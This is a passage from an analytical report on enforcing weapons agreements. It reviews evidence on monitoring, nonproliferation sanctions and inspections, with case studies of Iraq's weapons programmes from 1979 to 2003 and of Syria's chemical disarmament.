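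More frequent monitoring removed most of the problem. At sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3 per cent and statistically indistinguishable from zero, though Zou saw signs of gaming at some of them. Daily monitoring cost about $41,000 per site a year, compared with $21,000 for monitoring every sixth day. Random dates might be cheaper, but staff have to collect the filters by hand, so a schedule drawn up in advance could leak to the polluters. Plans for a surprise visit to a weapons plant could leak in the same way if inspectors need visas or an escort.

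### Reports from third parties

The Danish experiment also compared income that third parties such as employers and banks report directly to the tax office with income that taxpayers report themselves. Kleven and colleagues found almost no evasion on third-party-reported income and substantial evasion on self-reported income. Audits and threatening letters had no effect on third-party-reported income, presumably because there was almost no evasion to deter.

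This suggests that independent reporting can do more than occasional inspection. However, the tax authority assigned audits and letters at random, but not third-party reporting, so people who report their own income, such as the self-employed, may differ from wage earners in other ways. The true gap in evasion may be even wider, though, because auditors probably miss some unreported cash income.

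Third-party reporting works because a worker who wants to hide wages needs the employer's help. A government building a secret weapon can usually get that kind of help at home, because it owns or controls the laboratories and banks. Foreign suppliers and shippers are more like the Danish employers, because they answer to their own governments.

Monitors lose much of their value if the monitored party controls them. Local governments run many American pollution monitors. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether these monitors shut down when the same governments forecast bad air. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters showing this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. One monitor in Jersey City took 33 per cent fewer samples on days with a pollution alert.

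Assigning monitoring to an outside firm may not be enough to make it impartial. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* studies Chinese cities that signed contracts with the firms assigned to operate their monitoring stations. Air pollution dropped around the time of signing, which may mean that the firms were favouring the cities in return for the contracts.

A second trial in Gujarat tested changes to how the state assigned, paid and checked the private auditors who measure plants' emissions. After two years, 3ie reports, plants under the improved audits polluted less than plants under the regular scheme. Because the researchers assigned the improved audits at random, this is firmer evidence for independent reporting than the Danish comparison. The trial also took place in the same state where doubling the number of government inspections had done little.

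### Differences from weapons programmes

All of these trials began with known targets. Police had already bought drugs at each crack house, the factories stood at known addresses and the taxpayers had filed returns. None involved searching for an undeclared site, the task at which weapons inspectors have failed most often.

Randomised trials also need many cases. The Kansas City researchers calculated that 100 cases in each group would give them a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent fall in calls. A similar trial of nuclear weapons programmes would be impossible, because there have never been 200 of them and nobody could have assigned them to groups at random.

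The violators also differ in power. Crack dealers, employers and taxpayers are numerous and small, and they deal repeatedly with authorities they cannot expel. A weapons programme often has the backing of a state that can refuse inspectors entry, and it needs to succeed only once. A 9 per cent fall in injuries is a good result for a safety agency, but a 9 per cent cut in secret weapons work would leave nearly all of it in place.

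The people in these trials were already dealing drugs, running factories or filing taxes. The trials measured how enforcement changed what they did next, so the results are mainly evidence about delay and rollback. Because of the selection effect, the trials missed people who never opened a crack house because they feared a raid.

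## Statistical studies of sanctions, treaties and inspections against nuclear programmes

Unlike the trials, statistical studies of nuclear weapons can include countries that were deterred, because they follow every country in every year, whether or not it had a weapons programme. But without random assignment, it is hard to separate the effect of a treaty or sanction from the effects of other changes at the time.

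These studies examine why the number of new nuclear weapons programmes fell steeply. Nearly a dozen countries began work on a bomb between 1960 and 1980, but only Iran and Iraq did after that, according to Brown University's profile of Nicholas Miller, a political scientist who attributes the fall mainly to American policy. Christopher Way's list of weapons programmes, which many researchers use, also includes Syria, starting in 2000.

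### Why imposed sanctions have a poor record

Miller's argument, set out in an article, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), and a book, *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), rests on a selection effect. Governments with a lot to lose don't pursue nuclear weapons if they believe the threat of sanctions, so sanctions fall mainly on governments that expected them and went ahead anyway, and these rarely give in.

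The success rate of imposed sanctions can understate how well the threat of sanctions works, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 40 governments would each gain 1 unit from a bomb. Thirty of them trade heavily with the country making the threat and would lose 4 units to sanctions, while ten are already isolated and would lose only 0.25. A one-in-ten chance of detection and punishment deters none of them, but a one-in-two chance deters the 30. The other ten still start programmes, and if one of them later gives in, imposed sanctions have a success rate of 10 per cent, although the threat of them has prevented three-quarters of the programmes.

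Miller looked for this pattern in data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000. He measured each country's vulnerability by its dependence on the United States for trade, economic and military aid, and troops stationed on its soil. The threat also had to be credible, and at first it was not, because Washington had no record of regularly punishing anyone. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Congress passed a series of laws requiring penalties for countries that took certain steps towards a bomb, and Miller dates the credible threat from 1976. These laws resemble the binding commitments in the inspection games because they give a president less room to overlook a friendly government's programme.

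From the late 1970s, countries that depended on the United States were less likely to start weapons programmes. Miller (2014) concluded in his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and Nuclear Proliferation*, that this largely accounts for the worldwide fall in new programmes. Once a programme was under way, however, sanctions ended it in only three of 22 cases, and the failures include South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. That count comes from Miller's book and is given in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), where four scholars review the book and Miller replies. Selection can reconcile the two findings, because the countries most vulnerable to sanctions would tend not to start programmes in the first place.

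Imposed sanctions can still influence a government that has miscalculated. It may have started its nuclear programme before the threat of sanctions was credible, or expected only American sanctions and then faced broad international ones.

Imposed sanctions do no better on a finer measure. *The Right Tool for the Job*, by Petrovics, covers states that were seeking nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2012. For each year it records whether a state expanded or cut back its enrichment and reprocessing plants, which make the material for bombs, after other governments had applied a given policy. States under nuclear sanctions cut back in 13 of 208 years (6.25 per cent), and states free of them in 61 of 668 (9.13 per cent), a gap small enough to be chance. Petrovics suggests that coercion can backfire by making a government feel more threatened and so want a bomb more. But selection alone could produce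 the same figures, if the sanctioned states were already less likely to cut back.

The deterrence finding is hard to test because so few programmes ever started. The dataset in Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) covers about 6,200 country-years between 1954 and 2000 but only about 15 programme starts. Researchers have proposed more than thirty apparently significant predictors of who seeks a bomb. There are too few starts to tell which of these predictors matter, so the case for deterrence depends heavily on what happened inside particular countries.

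### South Korea and Taiwan

Miller's article examines South Korea and Taiwan in detail. Both had dangerous neighbours, relied on American protection, and started weapons programmes before Congress passed its sanctions laws. He argues that they had misjudged the risk of sanctions, so he would expect pressure to work on them even though it failed elsewhere.

Part of the pressure came from both countries' dependence on American supplies for their nuclear power programmes, which they began in the 1970s, shortly after launching their weapons programmes. Taiwan imported more than 80 per cent of its energy, mostly as oil. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands, most said that Taiwan had to accept them. Nuclear plants would soon produce half of its electricity, and the United States controlled the fuel.

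South Korea wanted reactors to help it recover from the 1973 oil crisis. Canada joined the United States in putting pressure on South Korea, and threatened to withhold power reactors unless it dropped its plan for a reprocessing plant, which would have separated plutonium from used fuel. According to Miller, South Korea and Taiwan both gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

The 1977 meeting is valuable evidence because officials gave their reasons, which can't be seen in a regression. But it doesn't isolate the effect of sanctions, because the United States was also threatening to cut aid and withdraw military protection. For a government facing China or North Korea, losing that protection may well have mattered more than losing fuel.

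Julia Macdonald, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, wanted more evidence of this kind. She pointed out that a government can believe a threat and still defy it. Taiwan, for example, may have expected the United States to abandon it regardless of what Taiwan did, or may have thought it could hide its progress. Miller agreed that the book needed more documents from the target governments, but said few were declassified and language was a barrier.

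Taiwan appeared to back down under pressure in the 1970s, but suspicious work resumed in the 1980s, although the IAEA was inspecting the island's reactors. The work stopped only in 1988, after Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute who had been informing for the CIA, left for the United States. The pressure of the 1970s therefore delayed the programme, and a second round, based on Chang's evidence, ended it.

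### Other changes in the 1970s

American sanctions laws arrived alongside several other changes, any of which might explain why new programmes became rare. Macdonald raised one possibility, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries formed in the mid-1970s to restrict sales of nuclear technology. Miller replied that supply controls should have affected every country. The Soviet Union, Japan and the main European exporters all belonged to the group, yet only countries firmly aligned with the United States started no more programmes.

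Jayita Sarkar, another reviewer, made the opposite criticism. She argued that American policy looks much less effective when the sellers are considered, because Washington struggled to stop its European allies exporting sensitive technology in the 1970s and 1980s. Miller conceded that these allies sold enrichment or reprocessing technology to Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil and Egypt before 1980, but wrote that there are no clear cases of European governments sponsoring such sales afterwards. This is a fair reply to Sarkar, but it supports Macdonald, because if European sales became rare at about the same time as new programmes did, supply controls may have caused some of the decline that Miller credits to sanctions.

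Sarkar also listed exceptions. President Carter issued waivers to let fuel go to India despite a 1978 law, and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan the United States gave Pakistan military aid while ignoring its weapons work. In the deterrence condition, each exception lowers r, the chance that a government acts on what it knows. Miller accepts that enforcement was uneven but maintains that it became much more frequent than before 1964. Both can be right, since uneven enforcement might deter countries that Washington did not particularly need but not those it relied on.

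Dependence on the United States also combines two effects. American troops give a country something to lose, but they also protect it, which reduces its need for a bomb. The timing in South Korea partly separates the two. It started a programme before 1976 even though American troops were already protecting it, so a constant level of protection cannot explain why its behaviour then changed.

Andrew Coe objected that Miller's book neglects the Soviet Union. He argued that if Washington had let its friends have nuclear weapons, Moscow would have let its own friends have them, and both superpowers would have lost influence. They therefore had good reason to work together to restrain their allies. Miller's reply mostly explained why American policy hardened, which he traces to China's first nuclear test in 1964, and left open how much Moscow contributed to the result. Miller's 2017 article partly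 supports Coe, since it describes how the Soviet Union used fuel supplies and safeguards to control its clients' nuclear programmes.

Coe also doubted that rewards work less well than punishments. He argued that a reward for forgoing weapons should have much the same effect as a penalty for pursuing them, provided that it is large enough and depends on the state's choice. In his view, France and Pakistan ignored American offers because they expected to get the benefits anyway. Miller denied having made a general claim against rewards, and said that Pakistan might have accepted a better one, such as a stronger formal alliance. Rewards that involve lasting cooperation look effective in Petrovics's raw figures, where states seeking weapons cut back in about 12 per cent of years with a nuclear cooperation agreement and 5 per cent of years without one. Selection could also explain this difference,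 because governments tend to sign such agreements with states that are already willing to cooperate.

The most serious alternative explanation is the NPT, which came into force in 1970. Matthew Fuhrmann, the fourth reviewer, suggested that Miller's comparison of the years before and after 1976 might reflect the treaty's influence. Membership could matter, but the treaty could also affect states simply by existing, because it made clear what they should not do and made sanctions easier to justify. Miller had controlled for membership in his statistical models, and found that membership and dependence each reduced the odds of seeking a bomb. He added that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty existed but the sanctions laws did not. This suggests that the treaty alone was not enough, but six years is a short period to test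 this, and several of the countries causing most concern had not yet ratified it.

Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu studied the effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Countries that never wanted a bomb are the most likely to join, so simply comparing members with non-members overstates the treaty's effect. They adjusted for this by estimating how inclined each country was to make treaty commitments in general, and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The adjustment can miss a motive that does not affect whether a country joins other treaties, such as a private decision to keep the nuclear option open. Because membership also brings IAEA safeguards, the result does not separate the effect of the promise from that of the inspections.

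### Export controls and the length of projects

Export controls might delay a bomb even if they deter nobody. In the 1970s the United States opposed sales of reprocessing and enrichment technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. Miller reports that in every case it blocked the sale at least in part or secured stronger safeguards. Pakistan still built a bomb, but losing a supplier presumably delayed it.

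The technology has become easier to produce domestically since then. R. Scott Kemp argued in 2014 that a country with fairly modest skills could build its own gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. A centrifuge plant needs no reactor and gives off almost no detectable traces, and most countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so undetected. Export controls could still delay the work, but they may also make it harder to find by pushing countries from foreign purchases, which intelligence agencies can trace, to domestic workshops, which they cannot.

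Nuclear weapons projects have become longer, though export controls may not be the reason. Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), mainly blamed bad management. Many of the later projects belonged to states with weak institutions, where rulers interfered in the scientists' work and rewarded loyalty over competence. Hymans also thought the Nuclear Suppliers Group achieved little before the 1990s, which would rule it out as the cause of delays in the 1970s and 1980s.

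If he is right, a slow programme is poor evidence that controls are working. But the two explanations may be connected. A government that can buy a complete plant from abroad needs less skill at running a large engineering project than one that has to make every part itself. Controls may therefore delay badly run programmes the most and have the least effect on the most capable opponents.

Miller suggests that sanctions that fail to end a nuclear programme may still complicate it and gain time for a change of leader or a better offer. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of researchers, assessed United Nations sanctions imposed since the early 1990s against three separate aims. It judged the sanctions effective about a tenth of the time at coercing a change in behaviour, but a little over a quarter of the time at constraining the target's activities, and about as often at signalling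 disapproval. Most of these sanctions concerned wars and terrorism, so the exact rates may not carry over to nuclear programmes. Even so, a study of sanctions that counts only abandoned programmes as successes will miss any delay they cause.

### How civilian reactors expose secret programmes

Miller found no clear evidence that countries with nuclear power were more likely to seek weapons, even though a civilian nuclear industry should make a bomb easier to build by training engineers, producing plutonium as a by-product, and providing an excuse to buy sensitive equipment. Twenty-eight countries built or inherited power reactors and never pursued a bomb. Only five began a power programme before a weapons programme, and only Argentina had a reactor running by the time its weapons programme began.

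He then ran nine statistical models, and none of them showed an effect of nuclear power on weapons-seeking that he could distinguish from zero. In one that controlled for wealth and industry, countries with a nuclear power programme had 1.4 times the odds of starting a weapons programme, while countries with a strong industrial base had about seven times the odds. Because so few countries started weapons programmes, these models could easily miss a moderate effect, but they are evidence against a large one.

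Miller's explanation is that reactors attract attention. Their owners buy from foreign firms, which gives intelligence agencies openings, and the plants are visible and usually under safeguards. To test this he used 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were pursuing weapons, which two other researchers had scored for accuracy:

| American assessment of the weapons programme | Country with power reactors | Country without |
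|---|---|---|
| Too low | 4 (15%) | 17 (52%) |
| About right | 10 (37%) | 11 (33%) |
| Too high | 13 (48%) | 5 (15%) |
| Total | 27 | 33 |

Analysts were much less likely to underestimate a country's nuclear programme if it had power reactors running or under construction, but they were hardly more accurate, because overestimates mostly replaced the underestimates. This suggests that a civilian nuclear industry made analysts more suspicious but gave them little more information about weapons work. Wrongful suspicion can weaken deterrence because it reduces the benefit of obeying the rules. The sample may also be biased, since governments choose what to declassify and may prefer to keep their worst failures secret.

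Among states pursuing weapons, those with power reactors were also under American sanctions more often, in 29 per cent of years compared with 8.9 per cent for the rest. And they had more to lose, because most reactors run on enriched fuel, which only a few countries make. In 2017, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes but only 12 produced fuel rods for the most common type of reactor.

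Sweden depended on American nuclear supplies before Congress had passed any sanctions laws. It began its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a bomb. By the early 1960s its reactors used heavy water from the United States, and using them to make weapons would have violated the spirit of its agreement with Washington. Swedish officials then chose reactors that ran on American enriched uranium because they expected them to be cheaper, and this brought American inspections as well. Sweden had other reasons to give up the bomb, but its energy programme had become an obstacle to building one.

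A government that foresees all this can keep its weapons work separate from civilian nuclear power. Israel had no nuclear power industry when it began secretly building a reactor and a reprocessing plant with French help in the late 1950s. American intelligence took a few years to discover the weapons programme. Of the countries that pursued weapons after 1954, four of the nine with a nuclear power programme got them, as did three of the eight without one. On these numbers, a civilian industry made little difference once a government had decided to build a bomb, and this may be because the technical help and the extra scrutiny roughly cancel out.

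### Sanctions that outlast compliance

Sanctions give a government a reason to stop only if it expects them to end when it does. Suppose a programme is worth b and sanctions cost P for as long as they last. If the government thinks it will get relief with probability s after stopping, then stopping pays when

s × P > b

If a government's losses from sanctions are four times the value it places on its programme, it will stop if it sees more than a 25 per cent chance that stopping will bring relief. If its losses are only 1.25 times that value, the chance has to be above 80 per cent. Tougher sanctions can make up for a doubtful promise of relief, but only if the chance of relief is well above zero.

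South Africa's leaders seem to have seen almost no chance that halting their weapons programme would get sanctions lifted, because the sanctions were also a response to apartheid. *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller's commentary for the American think tank CNAS, argued that the United States had since given governments much more reason to doubt that they would be rewarded for giving up such programmes. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 in return for sanctions relief and informal assurances, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that overthrew its ruler. Iraq, North Korea and Iran also had reason to conclude that limiting their programmes would not spare them. Miller recommended quicker relief and more involvement by Congress, so that the next president would be less likely to undo a deal.

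These cases could weaken deterrence as well as rollback, because a government that expects punishment whatever it does loses little by starting a programme. But this effect may be limited to countries already hostile to the United States. A close ally deciding whether to start a programme would learn little from Libya, because it has no history of hostility to be punished for.

Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) argue in *The End of Inhibition?* that the power, political agreement and legitimacy behind American policy are all in decline, which may also be letting allies escape American leverage. The United States supplied only four of the 33 foreign-built power reactors begun since 2000, while China and Russia supplied 19. In 2014 Washington had to accept a non-binding statement from Vietnam about forgoing enrichment, because Japan and Russia were willing to sell reactors with fewer conditions.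 South Korea gave way to threats in the 1970s, but in 2023 it won promises of closer consultation on nuclear matters and more visible deployments of American forces in return for reaffirming that it would stay without nuclear weapons.

Miller's results are hard to project forward because his estimates come from a period when many countries had no alternative source of fuel, trade or protection. If the threat of sanctions works because countries are dependent, the same threat should deter fewer of them as alternatives appear. A model fitted to data ending in 2000 cannot show how many fewer.

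### The short record of strong inspections

None of these studies isolates the effect of inspectors. Baker comes closest to a direct record, finding no known major failure under the Additional Protocol but repeated ones under the older agreements alone.

The contrast is encouraging, but there have been very few weapons programmes for the stronger system to detect. Way's list contains 17 countries that pursued nuclear weapons after 1954, and all but one started before the protocol's model text appeared in 1997. The exception is Syria, which had no protocol. No country on the list has started a weapons programme while inspectors had their full powers.

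Even if inspectors working under the protocol had found three secret programmes out of three, this would be weak evidence that the system is reliable. A system that misses half of such programmes would still have a one-in-eight chance of finding all three (0.5³ = 0.125). Its chance of finding ten out of ten would be only about one in a thousand, so that record would be much stronger evidence, but there have not been ten programmes to find.

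Governments may have held back from building nuclear weapons because they expected inspectors to catch them, which would count as a success. But governments with something to hide may have refused the protocol. Selection would then make the protocol look more effective than it is, whereas it makes sanctions look less effective.

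## Iraq, Syria and the Soviet Union: disarmament with and without inspectors

Statistics on nuclear programmes cannot isolate the effect of inspectors. The history of a single country sometimes comes closer, because inspectors may arrive, gain new powers and leave while the same government stays in office. In Iraq all of this happened under Saddam Hussein, and American forces later captured recordings of his private meetings. Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction and then continued its chemical attacks. The Soviet Union built a vast biological weapons programme while party to a treaty that provided for no inspectors.

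### Iraq before 1991

In the 1970s Iraq bought two research reactors from France. The complex that housed them, known as Osirak, came under IAEA safeguards. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter based partly on the captured records, dates Saddam's order to explore nuclear weapons to 1979, the year he came to power. That year Israeli saboteurs attacked the French plant that made the reactor cores, and on 7 June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak.

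Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, drew on new Iraqi sources to argue that the strike on the Osirak reactor set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, while forcing Iraq's scientists to take a harder and slower technical route. Saddam gave the work more resources and told the scientists to avoid sensitive foreign help that might alert intelligence agencies. This ruled out plutonium and large-scale enrichment with centrifuges. The scientists made the most progress with electromagnetic separation, which sorts uranium isotopes with powerful magnets, and first succeeded with it in January 1986. By 1987 Iraq had a special group for building the bomb itself.

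Whether the strike brought an Iraqi bomb closer depends on what Iraq would have done without it. The 1979 order suggests that Saddam might have started a full programme anyway. But critics of the strike argue that the French reactor was poorly suited to making weapons plutonium, and that Iraq would probably have lost its fuel supply if it had misused the reactor. The timing supports Braut-Hegghammer's view, since Iraq drew up concrete weapons plans and reorganised its atomic energy commission within months of the attack. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that such strikes can drive a programme underground and create a false sense of security, a risk that the later strikes on Iran have revived. Israeli intelligence first heard of Iraq's secret enrichment work in 1989, eight years after the raid.

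IAEA inspectors visited Iraq throughout this period. The bomb group worked at Tuwaitha, the nuclear centre that also housed the declared reactors, but the inspectors were there to check Iraq's accounts, which omitted the weapons work. At Al Qaim, a fertiliser plant secretly produced refined uranium ore. *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023), a former inspector's account of three disarmament campaigns, reports that American intelligence knew about this and the IAEA did not. Mohamed ElBaradei, who later led the IAEA, called the agency of those years "a beat cop with a blindfold". The failure led to the Additional Protocol.

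Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, before it had built a nuclear bomb. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of his weapons programmes, then ordered a crash effort to build one in six months. The scientists planned to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that was under safeguards. Inspectors checking the IAEA's accounts would have discovered the theft only if they had returned in time. American bombing in January 1991 interrupted the work. Braut-Hegghammer and another historian of the programme, Gudrun Harrer, both think Iraq would probably have had nuclear weapons in the 1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait.

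### 1991 to 1998: unlimited access

After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council set the ceasefire terms in Resolution 687 of April 1991. Iraq had to give up all nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. A new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) took charge of disarmament, and an IAEA Action Team handled the nuclear part. The Council would keep the sanctions it had imposed over the invasion until it judged that Iraq had complied.

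These inspectors had far greater powers than ordinary IAEA inspectors. They could enter any site and question anyone, and Iraq had no say over their nationality, their equipment or the length of their stay. Kelley estimates that the nuclear inspections took about 3,000 person-days in the field between 1991 and 1995, or 600 a year, compared with a routine cap of about 50 a year for a single reactor.

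Mahdi Obeidi, who ran Iraq's centrifuge research, recalled that Saddam ordered it to resume immediately after the war, and that staff brought equipment out of hiding. The threat of renewed war in Resolution 687 changed Saddam's mind. Iraqi scientists then advised full disclosure, because they did not think anyone could hide programmes with thousands of employees. Hussein Kamel overruled them. He had Iraq declare only what he thought outsiders already knew, and its first nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long.

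The nuclear cover-up began to fail within weeks. In the summer of 1991 inspectors photographed a convoy of trucks carrying equipment that had no use outside a nuclear weapons programme. In September the Action Team, guided by American intelligence, raided two office buildings before dawn and found progress reports on the bomb project. Iraqi officials kept the team in a car park for several days before letting it leave with the documents. When inspectors asked for a better explanation of the weapons research centre at Al-Atheer, Saddam let them destroy its eight buildings rather than provide one.

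Hiding the rest took a lot of work. At Rashdiya, where Iraq had developed centrifuges, Obeidi had to strip the laboratory to its frame, dig away the topsoil and build an exact replica without detectable traces of enriched uranium. At first he thought Saddam was saving the programme for later. By 1993 he had concluded that the deception was mostly a reaction to foreign pressure, because the inspectors had removed so much machinery.

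Iraq hid its biological programme from the same inspectors for much longer. It denied in 1991 that it had ever had an offensive programme, secretly destroyed its stocks, and kept its main production plant by claiming that it made animal feed. Inspectors had firm evidence of the programme by early 1995. That July Iraq admitted making biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan and told inspectors about the biological warheads and the crash programme of 1990. Iraqi officials, unsure how much he had revealed, boxed their remaining documents, locked them in a henhouse on his chicken farm and hinted to the inspectors that they should look there.

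Tucker (1996) divides the UN operation into phases of discovery, destruction and monitoring. In practice the phases overlapped, since these disclosures came after monitoring had begun. Inspectors had already uncovered the biological programme, and the defection mainly forced Iraq to admit how far it had gone. It is therefore only partly fair to treat the episode as proof that defectors find more than inspectors do, as some members of the US government later did.

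### 1998 to 2003: inspectors leave and return

By the late 1990s Saddam's circle had stopped expecting any reward for cooperation. Saddam told his advisers that they could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". In March 1997 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, had rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq disarmed. Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors in August 1998, and in October Congress made the overthrow of the Iraqi government official American policy. The inspectors left in December, just before four days of American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years.

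Iraq did not resume its weapons work after the inspectors left, Braut-Hegghammer (2023) reported in *Cheaters Dilemma*, a talk based on captured records and the private papers of Iraqi officials. This suggests that the inspectors had not been the only restraint. Some scientists proposed new projects, including biological ones, but their superiors refused because the work would break UN resolutions and risk punishment. Senior officials, including Saddam, repeatedly asked for confirmation that nobody was running a forbidden programme.

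Iraq took more risks with missiles. The resolutions allowed short-range ones, so it had a legal industry to build on. The budget of its military-industrial agency rose from about $7.8 million in 1998 to $350 million in 2001, much of it from illicit oil income. Engineers designed missiles around guidance systems they could obtain only by breaking the sanctions. Some designs exceeded the permitted range, but the engineers did little work on warheads.

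Inspectors returned in November 2002, under the threat of an American invasion. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range by about 30 kilometres and began destroying them. Kelley writes that the IAEA thoroughly documented that Iraq had no nuclear programme of any kind. The United States and its allies still invaded in March 2003.

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The occupying forces then did what no inspectorate can do and searched the country without a government in their way. The Iraq Survey Group had about 1,750 staff and visited 1,200 suspected sites. It found no stockpiles, only scattered old munitions from before 1991. Its second leader, the former UN inspector Charles Duelfer, explained the findings to American senators in October 2004, in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 108-855*. In his account, how far each programme decayed depended on how many people and how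 much equipment it needed:

| Programme | Experts needed | What happened from 1991 | Position by 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Thousands, and a large plant | The programme ended; design papers and a little equipment stayed hidden until 1995 | Further from a bomb with each year of sanctions |
| Chemical | Hundreds, with a few dozen leading specialists | Iraq gave up most weapons and its large known plants | Mustard gas possible within months, nerve agent in less than one or two years |
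| Biological | Perhaps two dozen | Iraq secretly destroyed its stocks in 1991–92 but kept its main plant | Could restart "quite quickly" using civilian equipment |

The nuclear programme decayed even though Saddam forbade its scientists to leave the country and kept them in government jobs. Chemical capacity recovered after 1996, when the UN's Oil-for-Food programme let Iraq sell oil to pay for civilian goods. Some of that recovery came from rebuilding an ordinary chemical industry. The Iraq Survey Group (2004) called 1991 to 1996 a period of decline and the next two years a period of recovery.

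Duelfer (2004), in *Comprehensive Report, Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence*, concluded that Saddam meant to restart production once sanctions ended, and to preserve the necessary knowledge until then. Duelfer based this on the regime's actions and on what people around Saddam believed. He told the Senate that he had found no explicit order to rebuild chemical production, and that he would not have expected a paper trail, because Saddam's ministers survived by guessing what he wanted. The conclusion is plausible but much less certain than the finding that there were no weapons. If it is right, Iraq was deterred from resuming production while the pressure lasted, but its ambitions had not changed.

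### War damage, inspectors and sanctions

Bombing destroyed all three of Iraq's declared nuclear facilities and much of its secret programme, but did not end the programme. Saddam ordered centrifuge research to resume after the bombing stopped, and the Al-Atheer site stood until inspectors demolished it a year later. The war's larger contribution was probably political, since Iraq would never have accepted Resolution 687 without a defeat.

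Inspectors found and removed what the bombs had missed, including tonnes of undeclared nuclear material. They also affected weapons they never found, so counting only their discoveries would understate their effect. Duelfer told the U.S. Senate that the inspections were far more intrusive than Saddam had expected, so keeping forbidden material endangered his main aim of ending the sanctions. That was a large part of why Iraq secretly destroyed so many weapons in 1991.

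Sanctions gave Saddam the reason to care what inspectors found. They also restricted his money and imports, although by 2001 they were weakening and some members of the Security Council were breaking them. The four years without inspectors are the best evidence that sanctions and the threat of attack could by themselves keep the programmes shut. But those years followed seven years of demolition, and restarting nuclear work by then would have meant rebuilding a large industry in view of American satellites. If the inspectors had left in 1992, when the biological plant was intact and nuclear documents were still hidden, sanctions and the threat of attack might not have been enough.

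No one can tell from the evidence how much each cause contributed, because each depended on the others. Saddam would have had little reason to admit the inspectors without sanctions, and he could have kept his weapons and waited for the sanctions to erode if there had been no inspectors. Braut-Hegghammer judged that sanctions and inspections together had been very effective, setting aside the enormous harm the sanctions did to Iraqis.

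### Why nobody believed Iraq

Iraq had disarmed, but almost every government involved thought it had not. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, traces this to Iraq's lack of a good option. Admitting more about its past would confirm that it had lied and give its opponents a reason to keep the sanctions, but the sanctions would also stay if it kept denying.

The secret destruction of 1991 made this worse. Iraq had burned, exploded or buried weapons without witnesses and had destroyed many of the records, so it could not prove its account when it later told the truth. UN inspectors told Washington and London privately in 1992 that Iraq no longer threatened its region and that the remaining work was accounting, but that accounting could never be completed. Inspectors added to the gap in the evidence by destroying centrifuge parts before anyone had studied them, which Kelley counts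 among the main mistakes of the campaign.

Saddam also had less control over his officials than outsiders assumed. By 2002 ministers were spending hours pleading with staff to cooperate and assuring them that the order to do so was genuine. Some staff hid centrifuge designs in their gardens, hoping to sell them or to use them after a change of regime. Others, told to avoid trouble, cleared sites of anything that might look suspicious and avoided the words "nerve gas". Inspectors took this for an attempt to remove evidence.

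Another explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had weapons, the "deterrence by doubt" that General Hamdani described. Saddam told his American interrogators this. *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds no new support for it in the captured records, in which officials worried mainly about being punished for what they admitted. Recordings made at the time are better evidence than what Saddam said as a prisoner, but they cover only some of the meetings, and he could have had both motives.

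The governments' doubts were also partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a government is 90 per cent sure that a state has hidden weapons, and that inspectors would have an 80 per cent chance of finding them if they existed. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that the weapons exist is still

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1) ≈ 64 per cent

If the government thinks the state is so good at hiding things that inspectors would have only a 30 per cent chance of finding them, the figure is 86 per cent. The disclosures of 1995 had this kind of effect. The CIA later admitted that they had strengthened Iraq's image as a skilled deceiver, although major concealment had ended that year. From then on, sceptical governments learned very little from a clean inspection.

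### Syria: a large stockpile removed and a smaller one hidden

In August 2013 a chemical attack on Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people, according to American intelligence. The United States blamed President Bashar al-Assad's government and threatened air strikes. Under pressure from the United States and Russia, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared 26 sites and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In November the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) adopted detailed requirements for destroying the weapons and the plants that made them. OPCW (2026) still lists these requirements among the decisions governing its reports. Despite the civil war, ships had carried the last of the declared chemicals out of Syria by the summer of 2014.

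Chemical attacks continued, and from 2014 investigators found that chlorine was regularly being used as a weapon. Attackers had turned to a chemical that states may keep. The Convention forbids using chlorine as a weapon but does not require states to give it up, because it has so many civilian uses. Nerve agent also reappeared. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. The sarin must have come either from a hidden stock or from new production, so the disarmament of 2013 had been incomplete or had not lasted.

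The OPCW had suspected this. Its staff identified 26 problems with Syria's declaration, and 19 were still unresolved in mid-2025, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). In 2023 the organisation said it could not consider the declaration accurate and complete.

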